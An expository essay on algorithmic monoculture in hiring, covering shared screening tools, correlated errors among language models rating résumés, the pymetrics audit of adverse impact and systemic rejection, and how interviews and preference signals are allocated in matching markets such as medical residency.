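If many employers buy the same screening software, a flaw in it can keep a candidate from getting any job they apply for, whereas a bias shared by a whole hiring panel can keep them from getting one. Researchers call many employers' reliance on the same or similar screening algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", a term borrowed from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that plants a single crop. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2023 more than 60 companies in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American firms, used tools from one vendor, HireVue.

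### Two employers and one tool

An employer has good reason to use the most accurate tool it can get, but if its rivals use the same one, they may all make worse hires. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this for two employers that hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each employer can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately.

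Suppose two employers are choosing among three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either employer. Suppose also that each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely if an employer draws it up itself, and 0.46 times as likely if the shared tool does. The best candidate then comes first 57 per cent of the time in an employer's own ranking and 60 per cent of the time in the shared tool's. The table gives the average value of the employer's hire.

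| | Rival ranks candidates itself | Rival uses the shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Employer ranks candidates itself | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Employer uses the shared tool | 1.277 | 1.236 |

An employer gets a better hire with the shared tool whatever its rival does, so both use it. They average 1.236, but would average 1.241 if neither used it. This loss, less than half a per cent in this example, comes from the second hire. If the shared ranking puts the best candidate last, neither employer hires that person, whereas a second employer with its own ranking might notice the mistake.

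### Larger markets

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, extend the comparison to many employers and to candidates with their own preferences. Every employer wants the candidates with the highest true value but sees only a score, which is the true value plus a random error. A candidate's error is the same at every employer if they share a tool, and independent across employers if they evaluate candidates separately. The outcome is a stable matching based on the scores.

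One of their simulations has 25 employers with enough jobs for half the candidates. Candidates' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, evaluation errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and candidates' preferences over employers are random. If we apply their equations to a very large market of this kind, every employer has the same cutoff, which is 0.5 when employers share a tool and about 0.96 when they evaluate candidates separately.

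| True value | Shared tool: any job | Separate evaluations: any job | Separate evaluations: first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | Almost 100% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With the shared tool, a score above the cutoff brings an offer from every employer, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. With separate evaluations, one good score out of 25 is enough to get a job, but it may come from an employer low on the candidate's list. A candidate worth 0.9 has a better chance of getting the best job with the shared tool, but is nearly certain to get some job with separate evaluations. Someone who can't afford to be unemployed might well prefer separate evaluations.

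Employers do better with separate evaluations. Their hires have an average true value of 0.749, compared with 0.667 under the shared tool and 0.75 if employers knew everyone's true value. Almost every candidate gets at least one error close to 0.5 in 25 attempts, so their best scores put them in nearly the right order. Peng and Garg prove that with enough employers the selection becomes almost perfect, as long as very large errors are rare enough. If they are more common, a single very large error can decide who gets a job. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites a later proof by Peng and Garg that in such cases separate evaluations end up giving all candidates the same chance, whatever their value.

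In this model, applying to more employers doesn't improve a candidate's chance of a job under a shared tool, because the score is the same each time. When employers evaluate candidates separately, each application is another chance, which favours people with the time and money to apply widely. Peng and Garg cite figures from American college admissions, where students who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Differences in the number of applications also make separate evaluations less accurate, since a weaker candidate with many applications can beat a stronger one with few.

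### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers that buy screening tools from different vendors can still reject the same people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared a quarter of the ratings with human ones. The models tended to make the same errors, and the more accurate models had more errors in common. A separate test used multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing.

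In a simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those résumés may have suited none of the jobs, so the rejections were not necessarily all errors.

In simulated matches with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, the results mostly followed the theory. When every employer used the same model, the strongest applicants were less likely to find work than when employers used different models, but those who did find work got employers they liked more. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job. When employers ranked people independently at random, sending the extra applications multiplied that chance by about seven.

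Employers did best when they all used the newest models, even though these made more similar mistakes than a random mix did. The theory did not predict this result, which shows that accuracy can matter more than variety. The models in the test date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. If accuracy and shared errors still rise together, employers that use today's models may make even more similar decisions.

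### The pymetrics study

The largest set of real decisions comes from pymetrics, a vendor that had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. Bommasani and colleagues analysed its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could not veto or edit the research.

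For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database by how they had played the games. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the tool recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, 58 per cent of a position's applicants passed. The researchers count the others as rejected, because a position received about 2,400 applications and employers were unlikely to look at anyone the tool had not recommended.

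Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics reported similar results earlier.

The results change when each position is analysed separately. Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, after correcting for the false positives expected from testing hundreds of positions. They left out positions where too few applicants had stated their race. Of the rest, 10.6 per cent showed adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 per cent on Asian applicants. Black applicants sent about 26 per cent of their applications to such positions, and 31 per cent of them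 applied to at least one. If the tool had recommended all applicants to these positions at the rate of the most successful group, 11,513 more applications from Black candidates and 29,320 more from Asian candidates would have passed.

An example with two positions shows how pooling hides this.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
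| First position | 36 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Second position | 64 of 100 | 56 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 116 of 200 | 0.86 |

The first position fails badly, but the second slightly favors Black applicants and brings the combined ratio above 0.8. A Black applicant for the first job gains nothing from the second employer's model. The federal guidelines apply to each job separately, so counting by position is closer to the test in American law. But New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers, so a tool could pass such an audit while failing at one position in ten.

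These gaps alone do not prove that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the games predicted job performance, or whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps. The company says it tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

### Rejected by everyone

The same records show how often people met systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position they applied for. Ten per cent of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of its applicants, the overall average, these figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues did this calculation with each position's actual rejection rate and found that systemic rejection was more common than independence predicts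 for every number of applications.

The vendor could have caused this in two obvious ways. Some employers shared a model, since 42 models served more than one company, although few applicants encountered the same model twice. More often, different models scored an applicant using the same game results. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so one bad session could affect a whole job search.

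Another possible explanation is that some applicants were weaker than others. Suppose a fifth of applicants have an 85 per cent chance of rejection at each position and the rest have a 31 per cent chance. The average rejection rate is still 41.8 per cent. Even if every employer decides independently, about 11 per cent of people who apply to four positions are rejected by all of them, as are about 4 per cent of those who apply to ten. These figures are very close to the real ones. Correlated rejections alone therefore do not show that a shared tool is at fault, because competent employers that share no tool would also tend to reject the same weak applicants.

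Bommasani and colleagues try to address this by comparing their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched what would be expected if each company decided independently. But the experimenters made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so there were few differences in quality for employers to agree on. The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs. It is a useful check on the statistical method, but it doesn't measure how often real applicants would be rejected everywhere without a common vendor.

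A simulation gives better evidence about whether the rejected applicants had other options. Because software can score anyone for any job, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models, and got results for 939 people on 495 models. Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 models, or about 11 per cent of them.

Real applicants don't apply for 495 kinds of job, so in a more realistic version, simulated applicants chose only among models linked to the ones they had actually faced. Two models were linked if at least one real applicant had faced both. The simulated applicants needed 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. A recommendation only put them in the pile that a recruiter might read.

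The data have other limits. They come from one vendor, whose games may behave differently from tools that read CVs, and they end in 2022. About 60 per cent of applicants did not state their race, so the study probably misses some positions with adverse impact. Most people applied only once, so those who applied ten times are an unusual group. The records also do not include whom employers hired.

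### Does agreement between employers hurt the disadvantaged group?

*Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (Kumar and Vishnoi, 2025) shows that a group facing bias can do worse when employers judge independently, even though each new employer offers a fresh start. In the paper's model, two employers choose from two groups, and both multiply one group's scores by a bias factor, as in the models of shortlists. All candidates prefer the first employer. The second employer's score can be identical to the first's, independent of it, or a weighted average of the first employer's score and a new one.

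Let each group have size 1, each employer have 0.5 places and the bias factor be 0.8. True scores range evenly from 0 to 1, so the affected group's visible scores range from 0 to 0.8. If the first employer's cutoff is *s*, it takes a share 1 − *s* of the unaffected group and 1 − *s*/0.8 of the affected group. These must add up to 0.5, so

2 − 2.25*s* = 0.5, which gives *s* = 0.667.

The first employer therefore hires 33.3 per cent of the unaffected group and 16.7 per cent of the affected group.

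If the second employer uses identical scores, it hires the next people on the same list. The representation ratio equals the bias factor, 0.80, as in the earlier model with one central score. Across both employers, 55.6 per cent of the unaffected group and 44.4 per cent of the affected group get jobs.

If the second employer's scores are independent, it scores the rejected candidates afresh. They make up 0.667 of the unaffected group and 0.833 of the affected group, so its cutoff *t* must satisfy

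0.667(1 − *t*) + 0.833(1 − *t*/0.8) = 0.5,

which gives *t* = 0.585. The totals are then 61.0 and 39.0 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.64.

The ratio falls because the bias now disadvantages the affected group at both employers. With identical scores, the first employer has already taken everyone above 0.667. The rejected candidates in both groups have visible scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.667, so the second employer takes a third of them from each group. With fresh scores, the bias separates the groups again, and the second employer takes 41 per cent of the rejected candidates from the unaffected group but only 27 per cent of those from the affected group.

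Partial agreement between the employers' scores helps less than reducing the bias does. If the second employer gives equal weight to the old score and a new one, the same equations give a ratio of only about 0.65. With independent scores, the ratio would return to 0.80 if evaluators took about 11 per cent off the affected group's scores instead of 20.

Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study college admissions and let the correlation between colleges' scores differ from group to group. This can happen if, for example, one group is more likely to submit a standardised test result that every college uses. They prove that raising a group's correlation makes its members more likely to end up without a place and everyone else less likely to. If two groups have the same distribution of scores at every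 college, the one with the lower correlation does better, because its members have a better chance of getting into another college after one rejects them.

Both results hold in the same example if we let each group have its own correlation.

| Unaffected group's two scores | Affected group's two scores | Share hired, unaffected | Share hired, affected | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
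| Identical | Identical | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.80 |
| Independent | Independent | 61.0% | 39.0% | 0.64 |
| Identical | Independent | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0.96 |
| Independent | Identical | 65.2% | 34.8% | 0.53 |

As Castera and colleagues predict, each group gains when its own scores become independent, whatever happens to the other group. But the affected group gains only four or five percentage points, compared with about ten for the unaffected group, because biased evaluators give the affected group a worse second chance. Since places are limited, the affected group loses overall when both groups' scores become independent at once, as in Kumar and Vishnoi's comparison.

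In the worst case, shown in the last row, only the disadvantaged group gets the same judgment from every employer. A screening tool could produce something like this if it had little information about one group and gave most of its members similar scores for every job, but ranked members of the other group differently from job to job. Castera and colleagues show that this pattern can create inequality even when every employer's ranking includes both groups fairly at every level, so auditing one employer at a time would not reveal it.

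### The sceptics' case

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger. They mainly argue that, if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared tool leaves no more people unemployed than separate tools do. When two employers with one job each choose from three candidates, one candidate must be left without a job. If we know nothing about how the tools rank people, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being that person, whether or not the employers share a tool. Even with a shared tool, the second employer may hire someone the first rejected, because the runner-up moves to the top of the list once the first employer has hired its top choice.

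This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, though they acknowledge that employers who chase the same few people may leave some searches unfilled. It is less convincing for tools like pymetrics's. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 does not drop when better candidates take jobs elsewhere, so an applicant scored at 0.45 stays rejected. Employers might lower the cutoff if they ran short of people, but with 2,400 applications per position they would seldom need to.

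It also matters whether the same people are rejected year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance. That is more plausible for a tool that reads CVs than for one that measures cognitive traits with games.

They accept that separate tools can together contain more information than one, but point out that a vendor could combine them. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared tool that averaged all the employers' separate scores chose better people than either separate evaluations or an ordinary shared tool. In repeated hiring, where employers learn how good people are only by employing them, the combined tool again made the best hires. An ordinary shared tool did worst, partly because employers using it discovered fewer good candidates whom it had first underrated. Combining tools may be impractical,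 though, because someone would still have to collect every employer's evaluation of every candidate, and employers buy a tool to avoid that work.

The two-employer model left open how much quality employers could lose by choosing tools selfishly. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that it is never more than half. They consider any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no employer could gain by changing its tool alone, and compare it with the best possible combination of tools. Some of the people hired under the best combination would, in the equilibrium, already have gone to employers that hired earlier. There are two cases:

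- If these people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium is worth at least half as much, because it employs them too.
- If they account for less, most of the best total comes from people who would still be available. Each employer could switch to its tool from the best combination and, on average, do at least as well as the available person it would have hired there. Since no employer gains by switching, the equilibrium must already be worth at least half of the best total.

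The proof assumes that all employers value candidates alike and, roughly, that every tool is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. A tool with a strong bias against a group breaks the second assumption, and the guarantee then weakens and can disappear. Even when the guarantee holds, it allows a loss of up to half, which is not very reassuring. The small loss in the example with three candidates suggests that typical losses may be much lower. The theorem concerns only employers, so it doesn't show whether candidates are treated fairly.

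### More vendors, better audits or lotteries

Some critics want to stop any one company's algorithm from dominating a sector. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this might achieve little, because tools from different companies can make the same mistakes. If the tools differ but share a bias against one group, Kumar and Vishnoi's example suggests that using a variety of them could widen the gap between that group and others. Replacing a shared tool with several different ones is most useful when the shared tool has a flaw that the others lack.

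Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position and that regulators look for systemic rejection across employers. An employer cannot detect systemic rejection by itself because it never learns what happened to its applicants elsewhere. The vendor often can, so the team suggests that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data and that legislators consider giving researchers a right of access. Both ideas would take much less effort than redesigning the market. But they would only reveal a problem, and systemic rejection is not illegal unless it correlates with a protected trait.

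*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes a more direct remedy, choosing candidates by weighted lottery. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good, based on merit or need, and that a claim doesn't vanish because someone else's is slightly stronger. A fair procedure should therefore give everyone with a claim some chance, and people with stronger claims a better chance. In the simplest version, an employer draws one candidate at a time, with each candidate's chance proportional to their score.

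Suppose an employer has two interviews to give and three candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If the employer chose by rank, the third candidate would always be left out.

| Score | Chance on the first draw | Chance of an interview |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 37% |

If ten employers each held this lottery, the third candidate would miss all ten interviews only about 1 per cent of the time. The employers must draw separately, because a vendor that drew once and sent everyone the result would bring back systemic rejection. The lottery also lowers the average score of those interviewed from 0.85 to about 0.75, and every interview that the third candidate gains is one that a stronger candidate loses.

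Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires weighted lotteries. They note that Broome gives little argument for them beyond finding it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should get no chance, and they think fairness may simply require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, they add, more randomness is not always fairer. If two people ought to have chances of 90 and 10 per cent, giving the job to the first for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, however, argues that people with a claim have a serious complaint if they never had any chance of winning.

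Jain and colleagues also make an argument for lotteries that does not depend on Broome. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person, sometimes because of one other person's data in the training set. Always following one of these models treats an arbitrary result as a fact about the candidate. This supports a narrower lottery, in which the employer accepts people whom every good model ranks highly and draws lots among those whose result depends on the choice of model. The loss of quality should be small, because the evidence barely distinguishes these candidates.

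If every model relies on the same misleading evidence and places someone far below the cutoff, a narrow lottery would not help that person. Someone who plays the games badly but would do the job well needs at least one employer that judges them another way, such as by a work sample.

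## Who should get the interviews when there are too few?

An interview or a work sample can correct a screening tool's misjudgment of a candidate, but employers have time for only a few. Rules about who must be on a shortlist affect whom a single employer interviews. Across a whole market, the way interviews are spread among candidates also matters. If every employer interviews the same strong candidates, some jobs stay empty while other candidates never meet an employer.

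### Preferences that form at the interview

Deferred acceptance, as described so far, starts with everyone having a complete list of preferences. In practice, candidates and employers form many of their preferences at interviews and seldom rank anyone they have not met. A candidate and an employer who would have suited each other are therefore unlikely to match if they never meet. The clearinghouse still finds a stable matching for the lists it receives, but it cannot add names to them.

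Ashlagi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Matching with Interviews*, adapt the idea of stability to this problem. In their model, every candidate and every job has a publicly known value. An interview then raises or lowers each side's opinion of the other by an amount that nobody can predict and that averages zero. A matching has interim stability if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone has interviewed with the partner they get.
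- There is no blocking pair when people judge those they have met by what they learned, and everyone else by public value.

A candidate and an employer who never met can form a blocking pair. Suppose every candidate and every job has a public value of 10. A candidate ends up in a job that turned out to be worth 8 to them, and an employer ends up with someone worth 7. If the two have not met, each expects 10 from the other and would rather take that chance than keep their current match. Having every employer interview every candidate would prevent this, but with 1,000 candidates and 1,000 jobs it would take a million interviews.

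### How a limit on applications can fill more jobs

When employers can hold only a few interviews, capping applications can increase the number of people who find work. *Randomness and Fairness in Two-Sided Matching with Limited Interviews* (Beyhaghi and Tardos, 2021) shows this for a market with equal numbers of doctors and hospitals, where each hospital has one post. Each doctor applies to their *k* favourite hospitals, and each hospital interviews a limited number of its favourite applicants. Both sides then rank those they met in interviews, and doctor-proposing deferred acceptance produces the match. Preferences are random and independent, so no doctor or hospital is more popular than another.

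In the simplest case, each hospital interviews one person, which amounts to making an offer. In a large market, a share *e*⁻ᵏ of hospitals get no applications and the rest each make one offer. An application therefore leads to an offer with probability

*p* = (1 − *e*⁻ᵏ)/*k*.

A doctor goes without a job only if all *k* applications fail, so the share of doctors who find one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Applications per doctor | Hospitals with an applicant | Doctors who get a job |
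|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 86% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 98% | 67.6% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 65.1% |
| Every hospital | 100% | 63.2% |

The second and third applications help mostly by reaching hospitals that would otherwise have had no applicants. After that, nearly every hospital has someone to choose from, and more applications make it more likely that several hospitals choose the same doctor. That doctor can accept only one, and the others have interviewed nobody else.

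The best cap on applications per doctor depends on the market. It is one when there are half as many hospitals as doctors, and the formula gives five when there are twice as many. If hospitals can interview everyone who applies, no cap helps, because more applications always lead to more matches.

Beyhaghi and Tardos also find that, for any total number of applications, the most jobs are filled when everyone sends the same number, or as close to it as possible. An extra application helps someone less if they already have several, since one offer is enough. If each application has a 30 per cent chance of success, each of two doctors sending three applications has a 66 per cent chance of an offer. Moving one application from the first doctor to the second changes their chances to 51 and 76 per cent, which lowers the average.

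Giving some people more applications can do harm even if nobody else loses any. If every doctor starts with three applications and half of them get a fourth, that half's chance of getting a job rises from 68 to 73 per cent. The other half's chance falls to 62 per cent, and the overall rate drops slightly. Each doctor would still want the fourth application. An equal cap avoids this harm and also removes the advantage of people who can afford to apply widely.

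These results measure how many jobs are filled, not how much people like them. They also apply to candidates who look equally good before interviews. The pattern was the same in simulations where hospitals' opinions became more alike after the interviews, but real candidates differ before anyone meets them. A weak candidate may need ten applications to have the same chance as a strong one with three, so an equal cap may not give equal chances.

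### Interview hoarding

A different kind of cap limits how many invitations a candidate may accept. Whether to impose one became a pressing question in American medicine in the 2020–21 season, when the pandemic moved residency interviews online. Applicants no longer had to travel, so they could accept many more interviews, but each interview took hospitals about as much time as before. Manjunath and Morrill (2021), in *Interview Hoarding*, study what happens when candidates can accept more interviews but employers do not hold more.

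One of their examples, relabelled here, has three candidates and three employers with one post each. Every candidate ranks the employers X, Y, Z, and every employer ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*. Each employer can hold two interviews, and if a candidate declines an invitation, the employer invites the next one on its list.

| Most interviews a candidate may accept | X interviews | Y interviews | Z interviews | Final match |
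|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | *a*, *b* | *c* | Nobody | *a* at X, *c* at Y |
| Two | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *c* | *a* at X, *b* at Y, *c* at Z |
| Three | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | *a* at X, *b* at Y |

When the limit rises from two to three, *a* and *b* also accept interviews at Z. They gain nothing, because both end up in the jobs they would have had anyway. But they take both of Z's interviews, so *c* has none and gets no job, and Z's post stays empty. Manjunath and Morrill call this interview hoarding.

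They prove that the extra interviews never help a candidate if the match was stable beforehand and employers hold no more interviews than before. Any new interview a candidate gets is with an employer they like less than the one that would have hired them. Employers, however, can gain or lose. In a larger example, one doctor's extra interview leaves one hospital with a better doctor and another with no doctor.

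The theorem assumes that people already know their preferences, so it leaves out the main purpose of an interview, which is to help people form them. A candidate who accepts an eleventh interview may discover the job they like best. The result shows that congestion does harm, but not that the harm outweighs the value of what people learn.

A cap prevents hoarding but can be too strict, as the first row of the table shows. With a limit of one, *b* uses their only interview at X, where *a* gets the job. If everyone on each side has the same preferences, the best cap for candidates equals the number of interviews each employer holds. Otherwise it can be much lower. In simulations with 470 doctors and 400 hospitals that could each hold 25 interviews, a cap of five filled the most posts. Compared with having no cap, many more doctors were better off than worse off, and far fewer doctors had no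 interviews. An organiser would have to estimate the right cap for each market from that market's data.

### Algorithms that choose the interviews

An organiser could also decide who meets whom. Ashlagi and colleagues extend deferred acceptance so that a pair meets only when the interview could affect the match. Their adaptive algorithm starts by ranking equal numbers of candidates and jobs by public value, then uses the results of earlier interviews to choose the next one.

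1. Every unmatched candidate names the job they currently value most among those that have not rejected them.
2. The algorithm takes the highest-ranked job that anyone has named. From the unmatched candidates who named it, it picks the one whom the employer currently values most.
3. If the two have not met, they interview when the candidate's public rank is at least as high as the job's, or when the employer expects to prefer the candidate to anyone it is holding. Both update their opinions, and the algorithm returns to step 1. If neither condition is true, the employer rejects the candidate without an interview.
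4. If they have already met, the employer keeps whichever it prefers, this candidate or the one it is holding, and rejects the other.
5. The steps repeat until everyone has a match.

Suppose jobs X and Y have public values of 10 and 8, and so do candidates *a* and *b*. First *a* meets X, is disappointed and now thinks X is worth 7, so *a* names Y instead. Then *b* meets X, both are pleased, and X holds *b*. Finally *a* meets Y and both are pleased. The algorithm has used three of the four possible interviews. It skips the one between *b* and Y because *b* already has a job worth more than Y's expected value.

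In a market with *n* candidates and *n* jobs, it is very likely that nobody needs more than a fixed multiple of log² *n* interviews. This number grows slowly because log *n* rises by the same small amount each time the market doubles. The proof relies on both sides liking each other at least as much as they expected in at least a quarter of interviews. When this happens, an employer with an empty post holds the candidate. The chance that it doesn't happen in any of 20 interviews in a row is about 0.3 per cent.

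However, the multiple in the proof is 2,000, so in a market the size of the residency match, the formula allows more interviews per person than there are jobs. The theorem therefore describes how the number of interviews grows in very large markets, but an organiser cannot use it to decide how many to schedule.

Holding interviews in sequence is also slow, so Ashlagi and colleagues give a non-adaptive algorithm that fixes all of them in advance. It is simplest in a single-tier market, where all candidates have the same public value and so do all jobs. Each candidate interviews for a random set of jobs, whose size is again on the order of log² *n*. Candidate-proposing deferred acceptance then very probably finds an interim-stable matching.

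Assigning interviews at random can leave the lowest-ranked candidate without a job when employers agree on who is best. Suppose all employers rank 1,000 candidates in the same order, the 1,000 jobs look alike, and each candidate interviews for 20 random jobs. If everyone else finds a job, only one is left for the last candidate, and the chance that they interviewed for it is 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent.

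The solution is to number the jobs and have each candidate interview for a block of them close to their own rank. The 500th candidate would interview for jobs numbered around 500. Candidates of similar rank then compete for much the same jobs, and when a lower-ranked candidate chooses, their block is likely to include a job that is still free. For markets with several tiers on each side, the algorithm combines this method with random lists, and nobody needs more than on the order of log³ *n* interviews.

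Babaioff, Gil and Romm (2026), in *Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching*, reduce the number of interviews to about two per candidate when everyone on each side looks equally good beforehand. If a candidate is equally likely to be pleased or disappointed by an interview, they need two on average to find a job they like more than expected. Someone with such a job has no reason to leave it for an employer they have not met. Babaioff, Gil and Romm also prove that any algorithm that guarantees interim stability must sometimes use almost this many interviews.

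For 1,000 candidates, this means about 2,000 interviews, one after another. A second version holds many interviews at the same time. If there are at least 100 more jobs than candidates, it needs no more than about 14 rounds on average. At one round a week, 14 rounds would still take more than three months.

Both methods need an organiser with the power to tell people whom to meet. *Distributed Interview Selection for Stable Matching in Large Random Markets* (Cole and Jangir, 2025) proposes a rule that doctors can follow by themselves. Each doctor considers hospitals whose public ratings are close to their own, from safe choices to ambitious ones, and asks for interviews at the *k* they like best. The chance of going without a job falls quickly as *k* grows, except perhaps for the lowest-rated doctors.

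The constants in that theorem are so large that it guarantees nothing unless each doctor has thousands of interviews. The practical case for the rule rests on the accompanying simulations, which support it in markets of realistic size. The model also assumes that hospitals grant every interview a doctor asks for, which busy hospitals cannot do.

### Why a scarce signal is believable

A candidate can easily tell every employer, "You are my first choice." A preference signal is more believable because each candidate has only a few. Someone with five signals who sends one to a hospital can't send that one to another.

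Suppose a hospital has one interview left. It values a strong candidate at 100 and a weaker one at 70, but puts their chances of accepting a job at 20 and 50 per cent. The interviews are worth 20 and 35 to it, so it invites the weaker candidate. If the strong candidate signals interest and the hospital raises its estimate of their chance of accepting to 60 per cent, that interview is worth 60. Signals therefore help less famous hospitals find strong candidates who would come and identify interviews they would probably waste.

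Language models may make limited signals more valuable, because a candidate can use them to write a hundred tailored letters as easily as one but still has the same number of signals to send. If language models also lead people to apply to more places, employers with a fixed number of interviews will face more of the congestion that Beyhaghi and Tardos describe. This prediction comes from the theory, and the studies of residency signals do not test it.

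Who sends the signals also matters. Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2025), in *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets*, study a model in which people signal their favourites and every signal leads to an interview. When one side of the market is clearly smaller, signals from that side are enough for interim stability for all but a tiny share of participants, even if the number of signals grows very slowly with the size of the market.

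Signals from the larger side can fail if interviews change people's opinions only a little. Some people on the larger side end up unmatched and would accept almost anyone. Someone on the smaller side may have liked one of them from the start but never received that person's signal, and those two would form a blocking pair.

In American residency matching, applicants send the signals, and they are usually the larger side. In the 2025–26 season, otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat surgery) had 666 applicants for 394 positions, according to ENTtoday, so the theorem about the smaller side's signals does not apply there. Signals may still work, because hospitals choose among the applicants who signal and may also interview others.

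### Who benefits from a signal?

Otolaryngology introduced signals in the 2020–21 season, giving each applicant five, and most other specialties have since adopted them. *Exploring the Effects of Program Signaling on Interview Invitation* (Byrd, Dunleavy and Jurich, 2025) studied emergency medicine, orthopaedic surgery, anaesthesiology and internal medicine. In all four, whether an applicant had signalled a programme predicted an interview better than any other factor examined, including exam scores.

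The latest figures come from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the application system. AAMC (2026) calculated the share of applicants each programme interviewed, among those who sent it a signal and those who did not. The table gives the rates at the median programme for graduates of American medical schools (MD), graduates of American osteopathic schools (DO) and international graduates. Some specialties have a few gold signals for top choices and more silver ones. For these, the table uses gold signals.

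| Specialty | MD, with and without a signal | DO, with and without | International, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics | 86% and 59% | 83% and 35% | 24% and 6% |
| Family medicine | 78% and 49% | 75% and 45% | 12% and 4% |
| Internal medicine (gold) | 62% and 11% | 60% and 8% | 24% and 1% |
| General surgery | 35% and 9% | 21% and 2% | 5% and 0% |
| Dermatology (gold) | 61% and 0% | 33% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
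| Orthopaedic surgery | 26% and 0% | 5% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

Signals did not cause all of these differences, because people tend to signal programmes where they think they have a chance, and those programmes might have interviewed them anyway. Other information, such as geographic preference, can matter more than a signal. In AAMC's *Exploring the Relationship Between Signaling, Geographic Preferences, & Interview Invitations* (2026), the median family medicine programme interviewed 27 per cent of applicants who had listed its region as a preference but sent it no signal, and 14 per cent of those who had signalled it but preferred other regions.

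In *Impact of Preference Signals on Interview Selection Across Multiple Residency Specialties*, Rosenblatt, LaFemina and colleagues looked at whether signals helped some groups more than others in the 2022 application cycle. Applicants could send three signals in dermatology and five in general surgery and internal medicine. "Under-represented" applicants are those who are Black, Hispanic, Native American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Each cell gives the median chance of being selected for an interview, first without a signal and then with one.

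| | Women | Men | Under-represented | White and Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | 6%, 44% | 6%, 38% | 10%, 37% | 5%, 36% |
| Internal medicine | 10%, 31% | 9%, 29% | 9%, 26% | 10%, 32% |
| General surgery | 11%, 25% | 9%, 24% | 9%, 25% | 11%, 28% |

Signals raised every group's chances of an interview, even after Rosenblatt and colleagues accounted for exam scores. They conclude that signals had no negative effect on any gender or under-represented group, which is true if we compare each group's chances with and without a signal. But interviews are limited, so it also matters how much each group gains relative to the others.

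In internal medicine, under-represented applicants trailed other applicants by one percentage point without a signal and by six with one, and the latter gap was statistically significant. The ratio of the two groups' rates fell from 0.90 without a signal to about 0.81 with one, just above the four-fifths threshold. In dermatology, under-represented applicants were ahead without a signal and about level with one. These figures are medians across programmes from a single year, so they justify further checks but don't prove harm. The AAMC funded the study, and two of its authors worked there.

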